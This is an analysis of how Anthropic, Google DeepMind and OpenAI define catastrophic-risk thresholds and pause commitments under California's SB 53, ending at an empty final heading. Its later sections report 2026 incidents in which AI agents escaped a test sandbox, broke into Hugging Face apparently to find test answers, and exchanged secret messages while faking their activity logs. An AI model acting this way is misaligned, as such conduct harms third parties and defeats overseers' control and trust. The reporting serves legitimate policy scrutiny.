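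Anthropic changed the threshold for novel weapons between April and July. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reached the threshold if it significantly helped threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and deploy weapons that could cause damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In version 3.4, the weapons' potential consequences need only be "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19.

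When Anthropic lowered the severity condition, it also made the capability condition more demanding. Under version 3.4, the model must be able to substitute for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team that would otherwise have had to recruit a world-leading specialist must be able to use the model to get from designing an agent to releasing it. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and perhaps hundreds of such specialists worldwide. "Otherwise" means if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. This baseline is sensible because a comparison with last year's model could make every new model's improvement look small.

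Two hypothetical models show how the wordings differ. The first could replace a leading virologist, but only for a pathogen about as harmful as COVID-19. It would meet the July threshold but not the April one. The second could halve the time a team of experts needs to design something much worse, but the team would still need a specialist to work out how to spread it. This model would arguably meet the April threshold, because it gives significant help, but not the July one.

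The changelog dates Anthropic's revision to version 3.3, effective 26 May. On its updates page, Anthropic (2026) says only that the change was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". The new threshold is probably harder to reach overall. A model will usually be able to significantly help specialists before it can replace one, and few tests could distinguish a weapon as bad as COVID-19 from one far worse.

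Governments have reported about seven million deaths from COVID-19, and the true toll is probably at least twice that. Even the reported number is more than 100,000 times California's figure of 50. COVID-19 is a much easier benchmark to picture than "fundamental destabilization of global systems", though "consequences" could mean deaths, economic losses or both. A pathogen that killed far fewer people but closed borders for two years might be comparable in economic losses but not in deaths.

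The policy has two more thresholds, and neither depends on a death toll. One covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems that people rely on heavily and that could pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic is concerned about sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. For example, a model might secretly tamper with the training of its successor, which would cause no immediate deaths and an unpredictable number later.

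The other threshold is for automated research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. If the effective scale of AI training normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the pace. Anthropic chose this threshold because faster progress could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Like OpenAI's measure of self-improvement, it concerns speed and includes no estimate of harm.

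### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 came into force. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

Anthropic does not quote the framework's definition of catastrophic risk in its announcement. The framework appears to use the statutory definition, because Anthropic says in a footnote to its voluntary policy that it handles SB 53's thresholds in its compliance frameworks. The capability tiers matter more, since SB 53 lets the developer define them. Anthropic mentions a tiered system in the announcement but does not say what a model must be able to do to reach each tier.

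The list of risks is clearer, and longer than the one in the voluntary policy. The announcement names cyber offence, the four kinds of weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic's web page *Voluntary Commitments* adds harmful manipulation. The page uses threshold names from the mid-2026 versions of the policy, so Anthropic may have added manipulation after December, perhaps because the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess it.

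| Risk | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Covered |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No threshold | Covered |
| Cyber offence | No threshold | Covered |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Covered |
| Sabotage by AI and loss of control | Threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Covered |
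| Automated AI research | One threshold | Not among the listed risks |

Cyber offence is the most surprising gap. In version 2.2, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed more investigation and might need stronger safeguards, and it planned to settle the threshold in a future version. The 2026 versions have no cyber threshold, and Anthropic does not explain why in version 3.4. The plain-meaning definition may be part of the reason, since even a hack that cost $5 billion would not threaten humanity. But an attack that shut down the electricity grids or payment systems of several countries could destabilise global systems, which is one of the two examples Anthropic gives.

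### When only the legal document covers a risk

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that can break into electricity companies without human help but does little to speed up AI research. The model's hacking ability alone would not reach any threshold in the voluntary policy, so Anthropic's staff would have to check the compliance framework to see what the company had promised. If the framework requires a particular safeguard before release and Anthropic skips it, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty. If the framework requires only an assessment, Anthropic can release the model after completing one, unless another law prevents it.

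On cyber offence, Anthropic's legal document goes further than its voluntary policy, the reverse of what people usually expect. The promises in the legal document are also the ones a state can enforce. Anthropic listed this enforcement among SB 53's effects when it endorsed the bill.

The statute requires little on hacking because its definition leaves out cyberattacks that humans supervise. Whether Anthropic must plan for those attacks depends on its own framework and on the EU's Code, which includes cyber offence whether or not humans supervise it.

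A risk that appears only in the legal document also misses some of the scrutiny that the voluntary policy provides. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models' dangers, the safeguards in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. These reports must cover the threats in the policy's table. Anthropic may well add cyberattacks, but the policy does not require it to.

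Anthropic could change or drop the policy's threshold for automated research without breaching a commitment under SB 53, unless the compliance framework repeats it in some form. The policy does require Anthropic to publish a new version by the date it takes effect. This is stricter than SB 53, which allows 30 days to publish changes to a compliance framework.

### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

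Anthropic's main reason is that it would rather concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important than expand the policy to cover every legal obligation. It writes that the policy is "not designed to be comprehensive". In December it gave the related reason that the voluntary policy should describe what the company thinks best practice ought to be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

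Both reasons are fair. California, New York and the EU have different lists of risks and different deadlines, so a policy that followed all of them would be long and would need revising whenever a legislature changed the rules. OpenAI separated its documents on similar grounds. But the wish for focus doesn't explain the missing cyber threshold. Anthropic evidently considers cyber offence important enough for a tiered system in one document, and adding a single row would hardly make the other document unwieldy.

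In the same December announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 because companies would no longer be able to abandon their safety commitments quietly as models improved or competition intensified. In February, Anthropic gave up some of the firmest commitments in its voluntary policy, citing competition as the reason in a published explanation. SB 53 would have given those commitments little protection even if Anthropic had dropped them quietly, because the law enforces the separate compliance framework.

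### Whether the voluntary policy became looser

Williams and Freund explain that the early versions committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 standard for a model that needed it, even with interim measures, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which part of the standard it had missed. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

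Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest requirements are now in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, if a model can automate research, its developer should make a strong argument that nobody, even with the backing of a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing it. Anthropic must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but the roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments".

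Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The total risk to the world could then be higher than if nobody had paused. This could well be true, but every developer can make the same argument about the others, and nobody will pause if they all accept it.

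In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic measured a model's risk against a world without other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that a catastrophic risk from rivals' models did not make one from its own models acceptable. Under version 3.4, Anthropic may count the risk from rivals' models as a reason to go ahead. When this plays a major role in a decision, both the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, must approve the Risk Report.

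*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that gives its author's personal views and does not speak for Anthropic, anticipates complaints about the move away from "hard commitments". It replies that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A footnote in version 2.2 supports this, saying that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world.

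However, that footnote described an exception for a particular situation. In version 3.0, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause while others press on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic could have kept its general rule and waited to see whether it needed the exception, but it changed the rule in advance. The reply shows that the old promises were weaker than many people believed, but the new promises are weaker than the old ones.

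The policy now also requires Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. The company must show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and, in some cases, arrange an outside review by people with no financial interest in it. These measures could expose bad reasoning that a promise to pause would not. They would work better with a severity threshold, because without one, a reviewer judging whether "catastrophic" risk is low enough must first guess how much harm Anthropic means.

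Anthropic still firmly promises to delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the automated research threshold. The first is when Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are worse. A model that could replace a leading bioweapons specialist but could not automate research would cross the COVID-19 threshold without triggering either promise, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

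## Google DeepMind: severe harm defined through capabilities

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has published four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* since May 2024. None gives a number of deaths or a sum of money in its main text. The latest appears to be version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Its glossary has no entry for "severe harm" or "significant harm".

Google DeepMind's framework uses the terms "severe" and "significant" harm only within definitions of other terms. A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". A Tracked Capability Level (TCL) is a lower level, at which the risk is of "significant but not severe levels of harm". These definitions rank severe harm above significant harm but don't specify how large it is. Google DeepMind also gives no example of an event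 that would count as severe harm, whereas Anthropic replaced its old figures with two examples.

### From a path to a level

Google DeepMind sets each critical capability level (CCL) by identifying a foreseeable path to severe harm and then determining the smallest set of abilities that the path requires. The framework has one CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if, in certain "reference scenarios", it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. The framework does not include the reference scenarios. They presumably describe particular attackers, weapons and targets, so if Google has a working figure for casualties, it is probably in them.

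"Expected harm" is ambiguous too. In statistics it means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose severe harm began at 1,000 deaths, and a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 20,000 people from 1 percent to 2 percent. The attack would be severe, but the model would add only 200 expected deaths a year, far below the threshold. Google DeepMind most likely means that the attack has to be severe, since otherwise the CCL would exclude many rare disasters.

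Testing starts before the first external release of a new frontier model. Staff run "early warning evaluations" based on the scenarios, and give the model extra tools and computing power so that the results reflect what outsiders might later build with it. They also set an alert threshold slightly below the CCL so that a model does not pass the CCL unnoticed between rounds of tests. A model that reaches the alert threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If it is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply be to reset the threshold.

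Once a model reaches the weapons CCL, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+" for its weights. This starts from the second of the research organisation RAND's five security levels and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. For external release, staff also develop safeguards against misuse, which may include further safety training, monitoring and checks on users' identity. They test how easily an attacker could get around these safeguards, then write a safety case. The release can go ahead only if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable.

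All of this can work without a published figure if the people who choose the scenarios agree on what "severe" means. Outsiders, however, cannot check their choice. If Google had left out a chemical attack likely to kill 80 people because it seemed too small, readers could not tell from the framework.

### How the wording changed

| Version | Help with weapons | Help with cyberattacks | If safeguards are not ready |
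|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats, or an expert to develop new ones that could cause "an incident of high severity" | Fully automates attacks on weakly defended organisations, or enables an amateur to carry out severe attacks | Put deployment or development on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Substantially increases a low-resourced actor's ability to cause "a mass casualty event" | Drastically cuts the cost of attacks on weakly defended organisations, or cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | The response plan may include a hold on deployment or development |
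| 3.0, September 2025 | Helps low- to medium-resourced actors enough for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Helps enough with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No external release; no mention of a hold on development |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, with a TCL below it | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 |

In the first version, Google DeepMind (2024) gave one example of severity, a cyberattack that disrupts critical national infrastructure. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) came closest to a casualty threshold with the phrase "mass casualty event", which has no fixed number either. Emergency planners often use it for any incident with more casualties than local services can handle, which in a small town could be a bus crash. Version 2.0 may therefore have covered attacks with casualties well below California's threshold of more than 50 people.

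The change to the cyber CCL in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) probably matters more. Under version 2.0, a tester could try to estimate whether the model cut the cost of a high-impact attack tenfold, without having to know how bad a severe outcome was. Since version 3.0, the tester has had to judge whether the model's help adds harm "at severe scale", so the result depends on the word "severe", which the framework doesn't define. Version 3.0 also removed a number from the CCL for AI research, which a model previously reached by speeding up AI progress to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, and now reaches by making progress "substantially" faster than historical rates.

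In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Google's announcement of version 3.0, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write that the company had "sharpened" the CCLs to identify the threats that most need strict governance. That is a sensible aim, because a model can make an attack easier without making a disaster more likely. But a threshold that depends on severity needs a stated level of severity, and Google DeepMind did not give one. Seven months earlier, it had conceded that it was "not clear to what extent" reaching a CCL would translate into real-world harm. Staff applying the newer wording have to judge how much harm would result.

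The last column of the table shows that Google DeepMind weakened its commitment to pausing work and then dropped it. In 2024 the company wrote that it "would" put work on hold, though it allowed extra protocols as an alternative. In February 2025 it wrote that its plan "may" involve a hold, and in September 2025 it no longer mentioned one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is probably referring to this change when it recommends that the company reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and it makes similar criticisms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

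### Tracked Capability Levels and "significant" harm

Version 3.1 introduced two TCLs. A model reaches the weapons TCL if its help to low- or medium-resourced actors creates a material risk of attacks that cause "significant but not severe harm". Staff must then assess the residual risk before external release, as they would at the CCL. But they don't have to write a safety case, and Google DeepMind doesn't recommend a particular security level.

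A member of the research group GovAI, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the TCLs because safeguards can now start before a risk becomes severe, but objects that the weapons TCL and CCL differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google doesn't explain how to tell them apart in practice. This is a serious flaw, because a team whose model could help someone release a nerve agent in a railway station can't tell whether to write a safety case until it knows which word applies.

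The framework has no TCL for cyberattacks. Suppose a model could, without human supervision, carry out an attack that destroyed $2 billion of property. That would meet California's dollar threshold, but the framework's cyber CCL covers it only if Google considers $2 billion of damage severe. Under OpenAI's voluntary framework, that amount would not count as severe. If Google's standard is similar, the model reaches no level and Google DeepMind would treat it as acceptable for release, although the company's other safety practices would still apply.

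The other TCL, for "stealth and situational awareness", suggests that Google DeepMind uses "severe" and "significant" loosely. A model reaches this level if it understands its own circumstances, and can get around basic oversight, well enough that staff cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Version 3.0 used nearly the same sentence to describe a CCL, the type of level associated with severe harm. In April 2026, Google DeepMind changed the associated harm from severe to significant without changing the ability.

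Google's obligations grew despite the lower label. In version 3.0, the company called its approach to misaligned models "illustrative only" and set no rules for accepting the risk. A model at the new TCL gets periodic risk assessments, which cover high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research.

No source ties the TCLs to SB 53 or to the EU's Code of Practice. In a 17 April addition to their announcement, Flynn and colleagues say only that the new levels help the company evaluate "less extreme risks sooner". Some circumstantial evidence suggests a European influence. The Code requires signatories to set acceptance criteria for loss of control. Version 3.0 had none, and the stealth TCL provides them. The section on updates in version 3.0 also referred to managing "systemic risk", the EU's term, which version 3.1 replaced with "significant and severe risk". Google may have meant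 the two tiers together to cover what the EU calls systemic risk.

The case for a link to SB 53 is weaker. A lower tier for weapons would be useful to a company whose threshold for severe harm was far above 50 casualties, but Google has not disclosed its threshold. The weapons TCL and SB 53's definition both use the words "material risk", but Google DeepMind was already using them in February 2025, before SB 53 became a bill about safety frameworks.

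### Accepting the risk that remains

Once a model has reached a TCL or CCL for misuse, staff decide whether the residual risk is acceptable by weighing how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, how often people have tried this kind of misuse, and what other public models can do. Google DeepMind reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

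For example, suppose the chance of a chemical attack that kills 5,000 people would be 1 percent a year without generative AI, and a rival's poorly protected model has raised it to 3 percent. Google then releases an equally capable model with equally poor safeguards, and the chance rises to 3.1 percent. The CCL's baseline is a world without generative AI, and compared with that world, a model like this can add two percentage points, or 100 expected deaths a year. Compared with a world that already has the rival's model, Google's release adds 0.1 percentage points, or five expected deaths a year.

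The attack is equally severe in both calculations, so a published severity threshold would not be enough to determine whether Google could release the model. That also depends on how careless its competitors have been.

A reasonable argument for the clause is that if attackers can already use another model, withholding Google's deprives legitimate users and protects almost nobody. But the clause has the same weakness as Anthropic's case against pausing alone, since every developer can point to the others. The rival might also repair its safeguards later, leaving Google's model the easiest to misuse. Google DeepMind allows for updates to its risk assessments after release, but doesn't list a rival's repaired safeguards as a reason for an update.

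Google DeepMind has broadened the clause over time. Version 2.0 applied it only to the security of model weights, and only where the comparable models had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 extended it to safeguards against misuse and dropped the condition about the comparable models' record. The clause still doesn't apply to deployment safeguards for models that can speed up or automate AI research.

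OpenAI's comparable exception requires a public announcement and stronger protection than the competitor's, but Google DeepMind's clause requires neither. California's definition of catastrophic risk is stricter than both on one point, because it covers dangerous information even when the only other source is a rival's chatbot.

Google DeepMind can also go below the recommended security level if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's weights openly outweigh the risks. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove most of the safeguards, so releasing them means accepting some risk of severe harm in return for other benefits. That may sometimes be right, but the framework doesn't specify how much benefit would justify how much risk.

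It is also unclear who would make the decision. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three internal councils that might approve a response plan. Version 3.1 adds a section on governance, but it names nobody and refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews only in general terms. The Future of Life Institute complains that outsiders cannot tell which body could halt a release independently of the company's executives. Its panel of seven experts gave Google DeepMind's safety framework a C, OpenAI's a C+ and Anthropic's a B-. The gaps are small, and each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence, so the ranking is less informative than the panel's specific advice to make the thresholds measurable, which it also gave to OpenAI and Meta.

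### Which document Google uses for SB 53

According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, SB 53 covers Google DeepMind. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not appear to have said which document is its frontier AI framework under the act, but it is almost certainly version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework.

The GovAI author found no sign of a separate compliance framework from Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute lists only version 3.1 of the company's framework, but this is weak evidence that no other exists, because the list omits a legal document that OpenAI published a few days before the institute stopped collecting material.

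The best evidence is in the changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1, which correspond to requirements in SB 53. The statute requires a framework to cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders. Version 3.0 dealt with the theft of weights. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added unauthorised modification throughout and raised its security standard to deal with insiders. The statute also requires a framework to cover how the developer decides whether it has substantially modified a model, and how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out the framework. Version 3.1 has new passages on both.

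Google DeepMind also changed its commitment on revisions to fit California's statute. It used to say that it would update the framework at least once a year, and now says that it will review it. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that the statute requires a yearly review, with updates "as appropriate".

Version 3.1 does not include the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. It names SB 53 only in a footnote, which links to the page where Anthropic announced its own compliance framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both include the figure of 50 people in their legal documents. The Future of Life Institute quotes Anthropic's threshold as more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in financial damages.

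Leaving out the statutory definition is probably not a violation in itself, because the definition applies whether or not the developer repeats it. But the omission would make it harder for Google to show that its framework covers harms as small as the statutory threshold. If the Attorney General asked how Google plans for an unsupervised cyberattack that might seriously injure 60 people, Google would have to argue either that such an attack is "severe" or that its general safety practices are enough.

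Using a single document benefits the public because any firm commitment in version 3.1 is presumably enforceable, unlike OpenAI's voluntary promise to halt development. The GovAI author thinks the other two companies had no need to separate their documents, and tentatively welcomes Google's choice. However, version 3.1 contains few firm commitments. Google DeepMind "recommends" security levels, "may" engage outside experts, and "aims" to tell governments about a model that poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. By 22 September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, the company had already dropped the wording about putting development on hold.

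## Two tests in 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and therefore California law, by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. In September OpenAI restricted access to a far more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, because of its hacking ability. Between the two releases, OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers during a test, and California officials had to say whether SB 53 required a report. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and the limits on Astra both depended on the wording of OpenAI's own documents. The amount of harm anyone had suffered mattered only in the case of the break-in.

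### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report released with the model, says the model was the first the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but applied the rating as a precaution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it OpenAI's "first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

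Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For cybersecurity, some safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing the model, and others to stop the model itself from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, the watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

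OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had explained in the safety report that it needs these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts.

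Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could hardly be sure the new model lacked autonomy.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, since a model that can hack but can't stay on task for long is less likely to do serious damage on its own. But the company handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability without being able to prove it, yet concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy without being able to measure that properly. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the disputed safeguards even on its own reading.

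### How a company's wording can become enforceable

In February, SB 53 presumably still required OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework. To win a penalty, California's Attorney General would have had to prove that the framework required the disputed safeguards for this model and that OpenAI had released the model without them. He would not have had to prove that the model had hurt anyone or was likely to hurt more than 50 people, the statute's casualty threshold, so a different threshold would not have changed the complaint.

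Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they also tend to give laws that impose penalties a narrow reading, which would favour OpenAI. No court appears to have decided which approach applies to a safety framework under SB 53. The act's exemption for good faith covers statements, not failures to follow a framework, so an honest misreading would not have been a complete defence. It might have reduced the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

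OpenAI could also have argued that it never established that the model was High, so the requirement never applied. That argument would have been weak because the safety report says the High treatment was "activating the associated safeguards".

The company could easily have avoided the dispute by writing the autonomy condition into the framework before the release and publishing the change with a justification. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a developer to adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and change it when necessary.

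The Attorney General's office told Nolan it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said in an interview that he was building an AI accountability programme. The investigation described in Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), however, concerned sexual images made with xAI's chatbot. California does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex by the start of December 2026, so the legal theory is still untested.

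### Astra and the Critical rating

In July, critics made a similar complaint about the unreleased model involved in the break-in. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that it "looks awfully like" the model had met OpenAI's criteria for Critical, and asked whether the company disputed this. Johnston agreed that a plain reading of the framework suggested the same. A Critical rating would have triggered OpenAI's promise in the framework to halt development.

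OpenAI does not appear to have rated that model Critical. Astra was the first model to receive that rating, and OpenAI says Astra played no part in the break-in. Moreover, by July SB 53 applied to the Frontier Governance Framework, which contains no such promise. A watchdog that believed OpenAI had ignored its own framework therefore had a plausible case for a state penalty in February but a much weaker one in July.

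OpenAI's *Path to Astra* cites the Preparedness Framework's two alternative conditions for Critical, both of which concern what a model can do without human guidance. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it also found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system.

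These results all measure ability. OpenAI does not estimate how many people an attack using Astra could hurt or how much it could cost.

OpenAI then considered how the model could cause severe harm, either through malicious use or by acting without authorisation. To limit misuse, the company planned to give its most advanced cyber capabilities first to a small group of testers, and then to approved users doing defensive work. The ordinary version would refuse more requests. In a set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further filters and monitoring in addition to the model's own refusals.

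To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that this could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

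OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The framework defines severe harm by casualty and dollar figures, so these were formally part of the decision, but it's hard to see how they affected it. OpenAI does not explain how a refusal rate of 91.5 percent affects the chance of a disaster on that scale, or how small the chance had to be. The casualty and dollar figures are also absent from the announcement.

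### Whether any law required the restriction

No law appears to have required OpenAI to restrict Astra, and the company cites none in its announcement. SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, and the New York and Illinois acts do not take effect until 2027.

SB 53 could have required the restriction indirectly. OpenAI promises in its Frontier Governance Framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. If its staff had decided that Astra's risk would exceed those levels without access limits, releasing it without them would have violated the framework and therefore the statute. The EU's Code of Practice works similarly.

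In both cases OpenAI makes the first judgement. If it had decided that Astra was safe enough for everyone to use without limits, California could have argued that the company had not really carried out the assessment it promised, or had made misleading statements about the risk. California could not have won simply by showing that a more cautious company would have restricted the model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

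In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for the answers to the test. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for a hearing on 10 August, says the intrusion lasted several days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

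Anthropic then checked its own records and announced on 30 July that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Nobody has reported a death or injury from any of these incidents. At most one of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident could apply.

| Category in SB 53 | OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights, causing death or bodily injury | No: no reported injury, and no report that a frontier model's weights were the target | No, for the same reasons |
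| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No: nothing reported near 51 casualties or $1 billion in property damage | No |
| Loss of control, causing death or bodily injury | No: control was arguably lost, but with no reported injury | No reported injury, and the loss of control is doubtful |
| Deception of the developer that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | Probably not: no reported deception of Anthropic |

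The statutory figures determine whether a past event counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack that no human directed, and they evaded their developer's control. Both are on SB 53's list of dangerous conduct, so only the amount of harm kept the incident from meeting the definition. Even if the attack had destroyed $50 million of Hugging Face's property, the damage would have been a twentieth of the $1 billion threshold.

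At the August hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), OpenAI's John Lindsay declined to say whether the company had lost control in the legal sense. He said the answer depended on several factors, including whether the model was pursuing its assigned objective and whether humans could contain it. Without an injury, the answer makes no difference under SB 53 as enacted, but it would have under the July 2025 draft, which also covered loss of control that damaged property.

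### The argument over deception

The fourth category requires no injury. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, examines its conditions: the model must deceive its developer, the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk.

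They thought the condition about evaluations was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack a specified target in a controlled environment, not whether they would deceive the company or attack a real business. Deception was less certain in July, because the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody had said publicly whether the models had tried to hide their actions.

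More evidence emerged in late August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a report by METR found that the agents (models that carry out a series of actions towards a goal) had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and some 700 joined the attack. Faking a log looks much more like deceiving a developer than finding a way onto the internet does, although a lawyer for OpenAI would ask which logs the agents faked and whether anyone relied on them.

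Arnold and Llerena considered the remaining condition, on catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. In their view, an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries fell far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in property damage. This is probably the best argument against a duty to report. But the statutory test is what the incident demonstrated about risk, and even a harmless incident can demonstrate a lot. Before July, people could reasonably doubt that hundreds of agents would cooperate in an attack that nobody had asked for. If the same agents had reached a hospital network or a power company, the harm could have been far greater.

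The statutory figures still matter indirectly here. If SB 53 set the threshold for catastrophe at five casualties, the state could more easily show that the break-in had revealed a higher risk of catastrophe. Because the threshold is 51, the state must explain in more detail how similar behaviour could injure that many people.

SB 53 also leaves unclear when its 15-day reporting period began. OpenAI had publicly linked its models to the break-in by 21 July, so a period counted from that date would have ended on 5 August, weeks before METR's report. But if the faked logs are what made the incident reportable, OpenAI could argue that the period began only when it learned about them.

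Arnold and Llerena object to this design more generally. It often takes an investigation to establish whether an incident involved deception or revealed a greater danger. The state needs a report to start that investigation, but the developer must report only if the answers are already known. They suggest requiring brief reports of unexpected behaviour and safety failures, and applying heavier disclosure duties only to the narrower categories.

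### What officials said

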